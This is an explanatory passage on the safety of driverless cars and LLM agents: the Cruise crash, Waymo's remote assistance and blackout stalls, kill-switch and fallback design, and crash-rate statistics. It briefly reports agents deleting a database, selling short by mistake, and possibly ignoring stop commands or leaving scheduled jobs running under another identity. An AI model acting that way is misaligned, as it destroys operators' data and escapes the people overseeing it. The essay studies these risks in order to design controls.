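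Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE to add a minimum standard to the definition. He says a car arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. The driving entry in the table above follows the spirit of that proposal and is stricter than SAE's wording.

### The Cruise collision

A car can also do serious harm on its way to the fallback state. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car.

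Koopman combines the investigation's timelines. Counting from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

1. **0 seconds:** The car hit her at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly registered a collision from the side.
2. **1.78 seconds:** The car stopped, with the pedestrian underneath.
3. **1.83 seconds:** It began to move again in order to pull over.
4. **3.8 seconds:** A wheel started to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion.
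5. **Within 5 seconds:** Remote staff connected and saw the car already pulling over.
6. **5.8 seconds:** The software registered that one wheel was turning differently from the others, and began to stop the car.
7. **8.8 seconds:** The car came to rest. It had dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The software was designed to stop on the spot after a severe collision and in the outermost lane after a lesser one. It misclassified the impact, so it tried to reach the outermost lane. The car was already there, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

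Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before it moved. The car waited a twentieth of a second, but remote staff needed up to five seconds to connect. A ten-second wait would probably have given them enough time to see what had happened.

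A car that stays put in a live lane may be hit by another driver. After a collision with a person, though, moving is usually more dangerous, so this case needs a different fallback from the one used for a failed sensor. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software to keep them stationary in similar cases, as Krisher (2023) reports. A Waymo car that later hit a student in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A remote assistant called 911 before directing the car to the curb. The student had minor injuries.

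The company was much slower than the car to detect trouble. It had good evidence from the start, but that evidence didn't reach the people making decisions. One remote operator later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps, and a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. The first company-wide message that the car had dragged her came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision. By then, Cruise's communications staff had drafted a statement telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

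### Who controls a car that asks for help

In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, whereas in remote driving that person steers and brakes. In early 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a remote specialist's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

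Waymo's letter to the senator describes a similar process. The car sends a specific question, and the system assigns it to an available person with the right training. That person answers or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions, and it resolves most questions before the answer arrives. It may reject the advice, for example because a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path.

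Waymo said in February that it had never used remote driving. It has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph.

So the car has formal control, but an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 shows how much influence the remote assistant can have. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

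Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but the doubt is justified when the car asks about a bus. It asks because its own information leaves it unsure, so it is poorly placed to reject a wrong answer. The office also wonders whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection contributed. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staff, whose connections are slower, were not involved. The incident happened after Waymo's software fix for school buses, and it was partly due to a human error that a software fix alone might not have prevented.

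Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* goes further and says that all robotaxis have remote drivers. This stretches the word "driver", since Waymo's assistants don't steer. But Koopman is right that what matters is whether the car and its assistants are safe together, and outsiders can't easily judge that. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars get help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report that about 70 assistants worldwide were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

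### The San Francisco power cut

That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start at about 1:09 p.m.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later told city supervisors that the cars coped well at first. But by evening, the requests were overloading the remote staff, and cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes.

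A little after 7 p.m., about six hours after the power failed, Waymo announced that it was suspending the service (Mission Local, 2025). It told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. The cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, based on Waymo's data. A summary by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This figure probably counts stoppages rather than vehicles, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

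People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. In January, Waymo had described such obstructions to the state regulator as a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)), but even one 40-minute ambulance delay can be fatal.

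Getting help was also slow. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The process can be much faster. In the chaos around a shooting in 2026, a police officer scanned a code on a stuck Waymo car, reached the company's staff, and drove the car into a garage. Waymo said this took under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

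A small increase in the workload can cause long waits. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, and 70 assistants take 30 seconds per answer. They can handle 140 requests a minute, but the cars would send about 180 if nobody had to queue. A queue builds up until each car spends about two minutes waiting for every five it drives. If the questions get harder and each answer takes a minute, the wait rises to about nine minutes. If the cars instead needed answers half as often, at 30 seconds each, there would be almost no queue. (Only the numbers of cars and assistants are real, and those assistants also served other cities.)

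Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The queue supports that view, because waiting for an answer is a reasonable fallback for one car but not for hundreds at once. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order to clear the streets.

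Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This in effect raises the threshold at which a car asks a person, which should shorten the queue of questions but also makes the car more likely to go ahead when it should have asked. The 7,000 crossings suggest that many of the questions were unnecessary, although some of the cars may have crossed only after a person answered.

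Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This useful additional safeguard makes the number of free staff part of the operating domain. Under a similar rule, cars in San Francisco might have started parking in the afternoon, while there were still staff available to respond to them and space on the roads.

Remote help may also be unavailable in an emergency. The power cut disrupted mobile networks, and an earthquake could disrupt them more. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection, which is essential, but hundreds of them may need to do so at once.

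### Stopping a trading agent

A *kill switch* is a control outside the system that stops it from taking further actions. For trading, it has to do more than turn off the model, because orders already at the exchange can still fill. A sensible sequence is:

1. The broker rejects all new orders from the agent and revokes its credentials.
2. The broker cancels the agent's unfilled orders and waits for the exchange to confirm each cancellation.
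3. The broker compares the exchange's reports with its own records to establish what the account now holds.
4. A person or a fixed rule decides what to do with the holdings.

RTS 6, the European rule for firms that trade by algorithm, requires them to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately in an emergency. DX Research Group's minimum controls for trading agents include cancellation, credential revocation and a tested kill switch. Owners in its DX Terminal Pro experiment could also sell everything in an emergency.

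Cancelling every order can make matters worse, because some orders limit losses. Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of shares, with a stop-loss order to sell if they fall by 5%. If the kill switch cancels that order and the shares fall steadily by 20% before the owner wakes up, the owner loses $2,000 instead of about $500. The switch should therefore leave in place orders that can only reduce a position.

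Selling everything also has drawbacks. It may mean accepting poor prices, and a market-wide halt may prevent the sale altogether. If a broker stopped thousands of similar agents and sold all their holdings at once, the sales could push prices down and increase the losses the broker was trying to limit.

It is often better to reduce the agent's authority in steps. An owner might set these limits for a $20,000 account:

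| Loss this week | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Under $600 | Trade within its normal limits |
| $600 to $1,200 | Trade with orders half the usual size |
| $1,200 to $2,000 | Only reduce its holdings |
| Over $2,000 | Nothing until a person has reviewed the account |

The early steps do little harm when the alarm is false, so their thresholds can be low. The action gate has to enforce these steps. They are unsuitable if the agent's records are wrong, because an agent that tries to reduce a holding it no longer has will sell short, as one did in TradeTrap. A mismatch with the broker's records should therefore stop the agent altogether.

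### Running on the last good configuration

Stopping an infrastructure agent is often less dangerous, because the servers can keep running without it. The system saves each configuration that has passed its tests and run for a while without an alarm. If a later change fails or the agent goes offline, the servers run on the last saved configuration.

The kill switch still has to deal with the agent's unfinished work. If the agent is stopped after moving 60% of customers' records to a new database, neither database is complete. A good switch blocks new steps and lets a simple recovery program finish or undo the current one, unless that step is destructive and must stop at once. The recovery program needs a record of what the agent had committed to. Erman and colleagues propose that the system log the authorisation for each outside change, its effect, and any duty to compensate for it. Otherwise,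 if an agent reserved capacity on another network and then changed its plan, the operator might not know whether anyone had released the reservation.

Falling back to an old configuration can itself be dangerous. Suppose a company removes a dismissed employee's access at 10:00, and the servers then revert to the configuration from 9:00. The former employee can now log in again. Permissions therefore need to be handled separately from ordinary settings, with an expiry time on any saved copy.

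A more serious danger is a fallback mode that relaxes checks to keep the service running. Suppose the program that checks an agent's permissions crashes. If the system treats the lack of an answer as approval, the agent carries on without an action gate, and customers notice nothing. Treating it as refusal is safer, but then the agent can't make any repairs, even to the permission checker.

Erman and colleagues allow a fallback mode to do less, use less automation or work from older data, but say it "must never silently weaken the safeguards". For instance, a saved copy of the permissions could authorise a short list of actions until the copy expires. For anything else, a human engineer would need emergency credentials that the agent can't use. An alarm should also go off whenever the system enters such a mode, because the service may still look healthy.

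### What makes a kill switch useful

The switch has to be outside the system's control. A faulty agent may not respond to a "stop" message, but revoking its credentials at the broker or cloud platform works even then. Engineers also need to find anything the agent has started elsewhere. If it has scheduled a nightly job under another identity, that job will keep running after the agent has stopped.

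People also have to test the switch under realistic conditions, with orders waiting or a change half finished. Stopping an idle agent shows only that the switch is connected. The test should measure the time from pressing the switch to the system's last action, and check that the system reaches its fallback state.

How fast the switch has to be depends on the harm it must prevent. If an owner can accept a loss of $2,000 and the agent can lose $200 a minute, detecting the problem, deciding to stop and stopping can take ten minutes in total, which an attentive person could manage. PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds, and the Cruise car moved again after a twentieth of a second. No one could have prevented either with a switch, so these cases need a gate or an automatic rule that acts beforehand.

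Finally, the person responsible for stopping the system needs current information and an understanding of what stopping will do, so they can judge when to do it. They also need the authority to stop it without asking a manager, and it helps if the company doesn't punish people for reasonable false alarms. A sleeping customer can't monitor an agent or step in, so an agent that trades overnight needs automatic limits.

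### Starting again

Restarting too early can bring the fault back, and conditions may have changed while the system was off. A trading agent's plans may be based on outdated prices, and an infrastructure agent may try to repair something an engineer has already fixed. Actions pending when the system stopped should therefore expire, so that the agent has to decide again what to do.

DX Research Group recommends a staged recovery. The operator first reconciles the system's records with those of the broker or exchange, then tests that the repair works and hasn't broken anything else, and finally gives the system explicit permission to resume. For an LLM agent, a cautious operator would begin with read-only access, then allow small actions, and restore full authority only after those actions have gone well.

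It makes sense for an autonomous system to be easier to stop than to restart. One person should be able to stop a trading agent on a suspicion, but restarting it should require evidence that somebody has found the cause of the problem. If nobody can find the cause, the system can still return with less authority, for example with smaller orders or without access to production.

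## Measuring whether the system is safe enough

A company can often find the cause of one fault, but showing that a whole system rarely fails is harder, because serious failures should be rare in anything worth deploying. An agent that runs for three months without a disaster may be safe, or three months may be too short to tell.

### How much evidence a low error rate needs

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The *rule of three* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* trials without a failure:

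1. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Set that chance to 5%, the usual cut-off: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
4. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 server restarts without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. This is a 95% upper bound, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 restarts without a failure. To show that the agent in the expected-loss model deletes a database less than once per million actions, the company would need three million actions without a deletion. At 1,000 actions a month, that would take 250 years.

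Road deaths are rarer still. NHTSA estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). At that rate, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 294 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a death to show that it is no deadlier than average. The requirement rises to about 465 million miles with one death and about 617 million with two. At NHTSA's estimated full-year rate for 2025, 1.10 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026), the requirement without a death is 273 million miles.

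*Driving to Safety*, which Kalra and Paddock wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2016, made the same calculation and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had logged 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might not be possible to measure their safety accurately until a great many of them were on the road.

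Waymo (2026) said in June that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would drive 294 million miles in less than a year and a half. But Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 42 years of driving at Waymo's pace.

### Waymo's crash record

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a fleet operator can measure their rate sooner. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It compares its crashes on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

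| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The top row represents about three crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the count could easily be low by chance. But even if Waymo's true rate would normally produce nearly nine, about the most that is plausible given a count of three, that rate would still be around 85% below the benchmark.

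The reduction in injury crashes varied widely by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, a reduction of 96%. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. It was 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

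### How Waymo built the benchmark

Waymo's own researchers designed the method, and a journal published an earlier analysis that used it, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It has four main steps:

1. Take police records of crashes, and official estimates of miles driven, for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Leave out freeways.
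2. Count the vehicles that crashed rather than the crashes.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. Raise the figure for injury crashes, because drivers don't report about 32% of them to the police.

The second step corrects the mistake of counting crashes instead of the vehicles involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo divides its own cars' crashes by their own miles, so the comparable human rate is one per 100 miles. Using one per 200 would make human drivers look twice as safe.

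The fourth step helps Waymo only slightly. Without it, the benchmark for injuries would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those benchmarks probably understate the human rates slightly.

The count of serious crashes has a more practical weakness. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms the severity, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With a total of about three, a couple of late reports would change the rate considerably. The figures through March also imply about three, so Waymo apparently added some 50 million miles without another serious crash, but the newest months are the most likely to have reports outstanding.

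### The Insurance Institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers. It starts with the crash reports that companies running automated vehicles must send to NHTSA. For July 2021 to December 2024, there were 1,692 records of only 977 separate incidents. The study excluded about a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes.

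They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The statistical uncertainty range for this reduction is about 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

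| City | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 31 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 6 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 2 |

The IIHS press release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate in Austin 4% above the human rate. That figure is almost uninformative because it is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from a small fraction of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own data show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

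Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree, and their judgments fit the other evidence. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers marked "yes" but only 16% of those they marked "no". The researchers also counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

### Why the two results differ

Waymo's headline figure of 82% covers crashes with an injury, while the institute's 68% also covers crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the two figures are almost identical, at 82% and 81%.

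They differ much more in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the institute's data give about 76% fewer. Most of the gap seems to come from the crash rates used for human drivers. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use and corrected for unreported crashes, which gave 6.71. Without that correction, Waymo's benchmark would still be about 3.6 times the institute's figure.

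Waymo's choice is more sensible in principle, since a car in the centre of San Francisco meets more traffic than one in the suburbs. But it requires the company's researchers to make more decisions, so the institute's cruder method is a useful check. If the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives are much more dangerous than the region as a whole, the institute has understated Waymo's advantage.

The two analyses aren't fully independent. Both use the crash reports Waymo files and the mileage it publishes, and researchers from both organisations helped write the checklist of good practice for such studies. An error in the mileage would skew both results in the same direction. But anyone can download Waymo's data, and federal law requires the company to report the crashes, so a large error would be risky to hide.

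### What the crash rates leave out

Neither analysis covers freeways, so neither can tell California's regulator whether its ban on Waymo's freeway driving is justified.

They also can't show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute's sample had no fatal Waymo crashes, but by the rule of three, 50 million miles without one only rules out rates above 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without one. Waymo's larger record counts deaths among serious injuries and doesn't list them separately, because the company says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

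Neither crash rate includes driving that breaks the rules without causing a crash, such as passing a school bus or entering a closed lane. These incidents are useful evidence because they happen before anyone is hurt, and a company that waits for injury statistics will respond too late.

Empty cars also complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's sample were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. That is a good answer, but it doesn't account for the extra miles driven empty. If a robotaxi drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger, as Waymo's nearly do in California, its 82% reduction per mile becomes about 64% per passenger mile. This is still a large improvement on a private car, and human taxi drivers also drive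 without passengers.

### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). American companies have to report crashes but not miles. The institute counted 41 reportable crashes for Cruise's driverless cars and 64 for Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell which fleet was safer. Cruise's crash rate would have been more than three times Waymo's if its cars drove 10 million miles, and about the same as Waymo's if they drove 40 million.

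The crash reports have other problems that slow outside checks. General Motors and Cruise each filed reports of the same Cruise crashes. Companies redacted nearly all the descriptions at least in part, and some completely. The forms record whether automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash, not at the moment of impact, and they don't distinguish a remote driver from a remote adviser. Until June 2025, companies also had to report trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

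Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month, place and mode of operation, and to use the same injury scale as the police. They consider their own method unsustainable because people can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow. The mileage requirement would probably help most, and companies could easily meet it, since they already know how far their cars drive. Until then, a company that publishes only its crashes has given no evidence that its cars are safe.

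### Repair agents in a test cluster

Infrastructure management has no record comparable to Waymo's, and the best public evidence comes from benchmarks. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets up a working cluster of cloud services and introduces faults into it for AI agents to diagnose and repair. Its 90 scenarios include wrong settings, software bugs, failing disks and several faults at once. The agents can read logs and measurements and run commands. A language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist, and programs test whether the service has recovered.

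The researchers ran each agent three times on every scenario. They then repeated the test with the kind of unrelated minor disturbances always present in a real data centre.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
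| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

These models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones would probably score higher, but the pattern of failures may persist. Claude Code got both parts right 60.8% of the time on problems taken from older benchmarks, but 28.2% of the time on 13 scenarios of kinds those benchmarks lacked. Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%.

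One new scenario made a disk return occasional read errors. The STRATUS and Claude Code agents diagnosed an application fault every time, and none suggested checking the disk. In another, the retry settings made every delayed request repeat up to 30 times, so a brief slowdown set off retries that caused further delays and more retries. No agent identified both the settings and the shortage of capacity that together caused such failures. AWS's engineers faced a similar loop in October 2025, when EC2's retries lengthened its queue.

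Agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of the faults they had misdiagnosed. This is partly reassuring, since some agents corrected themselves after a first attempt failed. But others applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and in production the same remedy may hide a fault that comes back.

The repair rate doesn't measure safety, because the benchmark counts every failed repair equally. If an agent fails but leaves everything as it was, an engineer can take over. If it fails by deleting customer data, the company may not recover. The test cluster also lacks customers, other teams making changes, and years of undocumented settings. Clark and colleagues chose the scenarios for their variety, so the scores don't predict how an agent would do on the mix of incidents at a particular company.

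The sample is also far too small to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Even after 270 perfect runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.1%, and because the runs repeat the same 90 scenarios, the upper bound is closer to 3%. A company could collect better evidence by letting an agent propose repairs to real incidents for several months without carrying them out, and having engineers record which proposals would have caused harm. That wouldn't show how the agent reacts to the results of its own actions, so the company would then have to let it act with limited permissions for a period.

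### Profit as evidence about trading agents

A trading agent's profit is easy to measure but is weak evidence of its safety. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two fleets run by their company. One is DX Terminal Pro, the experiment with memecoins, in which only 16.2% of accounts finished in profit and the typical owner lost about half their money. The other had between 500 and 599 agents, with about 100 active at a time. From June to August, they traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Most used simulated money at live prices. The record spans six months, but the fleets traded for only about 90 days of that period.

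The second fleet had lost $217,000 by late July. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

How the agents handled risk is more worrying than their losses. They typically traded with five times their own money, whether the market was calm or volatile. An exchange liquidates, or closes, a position when its losses use up its collateral. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets and 4.3% in the most volatile. Liquidated positions made up 3.2% of all positions and 74% of gross losses. The simulated exchange also liquidated positions later than the real one would have, so real accounts would have fared worse.

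Agents that chased rising prices and had their trading frequency set to the maximum accounted for 62% of liquidations. Agents with the same style but a lower setting had none in 411 positions. By the rule of three, their true liquidation rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or higher if many of the positions depended on the same few days in the market.

Another failure occurred over one 48-hour period, when a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without the stop-loss orders that should have closed them at a set loss. AllPath's unarmed stop-losses were the same kind of fault. Neither would affect profits until prices fell, so an owner who checked only the balance could have missed both.

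Short-term profit is also mostly luck. Barton and colleagues found that when identical set-ups ran on schedules 15 minutes apart, one could lose $88 while the other gained $21. Identical prompts gave results about $3,500 apart. They had to retract three earlier findings, and they now treat the market day as the unit of evidence, because trades on the same day rise and fall together. By that standard, their comparison with ordinary traders is also weak evidence, since it covered only four days.

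Suppose an agent earns 0.05% a day on average, a very good result, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%. By a rough calculation, its owner would have to wait (2 × 1.5 / 0.05)² = 3,600 trading days, or about 14 years, for the average to become twice as large as its statistical uncertainty.

Some trading strategies look excellent until they fail. A strategy with a 99% chance each day of earning $100 and a 1% chance of losing $15,000 loses $51 a day on average. Yet there is a 74% chance that its owner sees a steady profit of $3,000 over 30 trading days. An owner who took that as proof of safety might raise the agent's limits.

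Better evidence would include how often the gate rejects an order, whether every position has its protective order, how borrowing changes with the market, and how much the account would lose in a sudden fall. An agent that passes all of these tests can still lose money slowly, which makes it a poor investment, but its owner can see the losses coming and stop it.

### What a safety case adds

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Philip Koopman was its principal author. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no technology. To follow it, a company must state its claims, give the reasoning and evidence for each, consider long lists of possible hazards,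 and have an independent assessor look for gaps.

Take the claim that a car will not endanger road crews in closed lanes. A company might divide it as follows:

- **Planned closures reach the car's map before the work starts.** The evidence would be a comparison of road agencies' notices with the maps.
- **The car detects cones and signs early enough to avoid the lane.** The evidence would be test-track runs at night, in rain and with some cones knocked over.
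- **The planner gives the closure priority over other hazards.** The evidence would be simulations in which a truck cuts in just before the cones.
- **If the car enters anyway, it slows down before it reaches anyone.** The evidence would be braking tests and recordings of real entries.

The company can use the safety case to find which of these steps is weak, but it can't learn that from a crash rate of zero. The safety case also helps with conditions the fleet hasn't driven in. A good record in Phoenix is poor evidence about snow in Denver, but the company has to state in the safety case which claims depend on dry roads.

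UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds after deployment. For the closed lanes, one indicator could be the number of times vehicles enter a closed lane per thousand closures they encounter. An entry without a collision would then count as evidence against the safety case, even though it does not raise the crash rate.

The weakness of a safety case is that the company normally writes it and can leave out dangers it didn't think of. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether each software release is safe enough, and treats its crash statistics as a later check. Its recalls show that it still released software that behaved dangerously. A safety case deserves more trust if it contains predictions that could have turned out wrong, and if outsiders can read it.

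Simulation has a similar gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about deaths, which the mileage can't yet provide. But replaying human crashes can't reveal the kinds of accident that only a machine would cause, such as Cruise's car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath.

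### How an update weakens earlier evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles include driving by many versions of its software. The company says it pools them because smaller samples would be statistically weaker. That is true, but passengers ride with only the current version, whose safety may differ from the pooled average.

Suppose the company replaces its software every four weeks and drives 16 million miles with each version. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the number in those four weeks would rise from about 11 to 21, which an attentive company would probably notice. The long-run average would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. If the update instead doubled the rate of serious injuries, the expected number would rise from about 0.2 to 0.4, so there would most likely be none in either case.

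Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence. If the update changes only how the car chooses a parking space, the earlier evidence about intersections should still apply. But someone has to show that the change can't affect intersections, and such side effects are easy to miss, as with Waymo's school-bus fault.

The problem is worse for LLM agents. When a company replaces the model inside a repair agent, every decision may change at once, so the previous model's record is mainly useful for deciding what to test. The permissions, gates and backups around the agent don't change with the model, so evidence about them is still useful.

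### Which comparison is fair

Waymo and the insurance institute both compare robotaxis with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for judging whether replacing ordinary driving reduces injuries. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars that are only slightly better than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. But a cyclist hit by a robotaxi has a reasonable complaint if a sober driver would have avoided the crash, even if total injuries have fallen.

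That cyclist would prefer a comparison with a careful human. Waymo makes this comparison in simulated collisions, using a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. Nobody has a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, with some overlap. As a rough estimate, if careful driving prevented half of all injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than a careful driver's.

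The third comparison is with the best available alternative, including other automation. Newer cars crash less because they have automatic braking and other aids. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models. The standard should rise as the alternatives improve. If another company's robotaxis became twice as safe as Waymo's, being safer than the average human driver would no longer justify using the less safe system.

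For trading and infrastructure, this third comparison is often the most informative. In the second trading fleet, a fixed rule that closed each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain beat the agents' own decisions by 0.39% per position, although it still didn't make a profit. An owner who wants safer exits could therefore use a fixed rule instead of a language model. SREGym compares agents only with one another, so a repair rate of 78.5% doesn't show whether an agent is better than an on-call engineer or a script that restarts the service.

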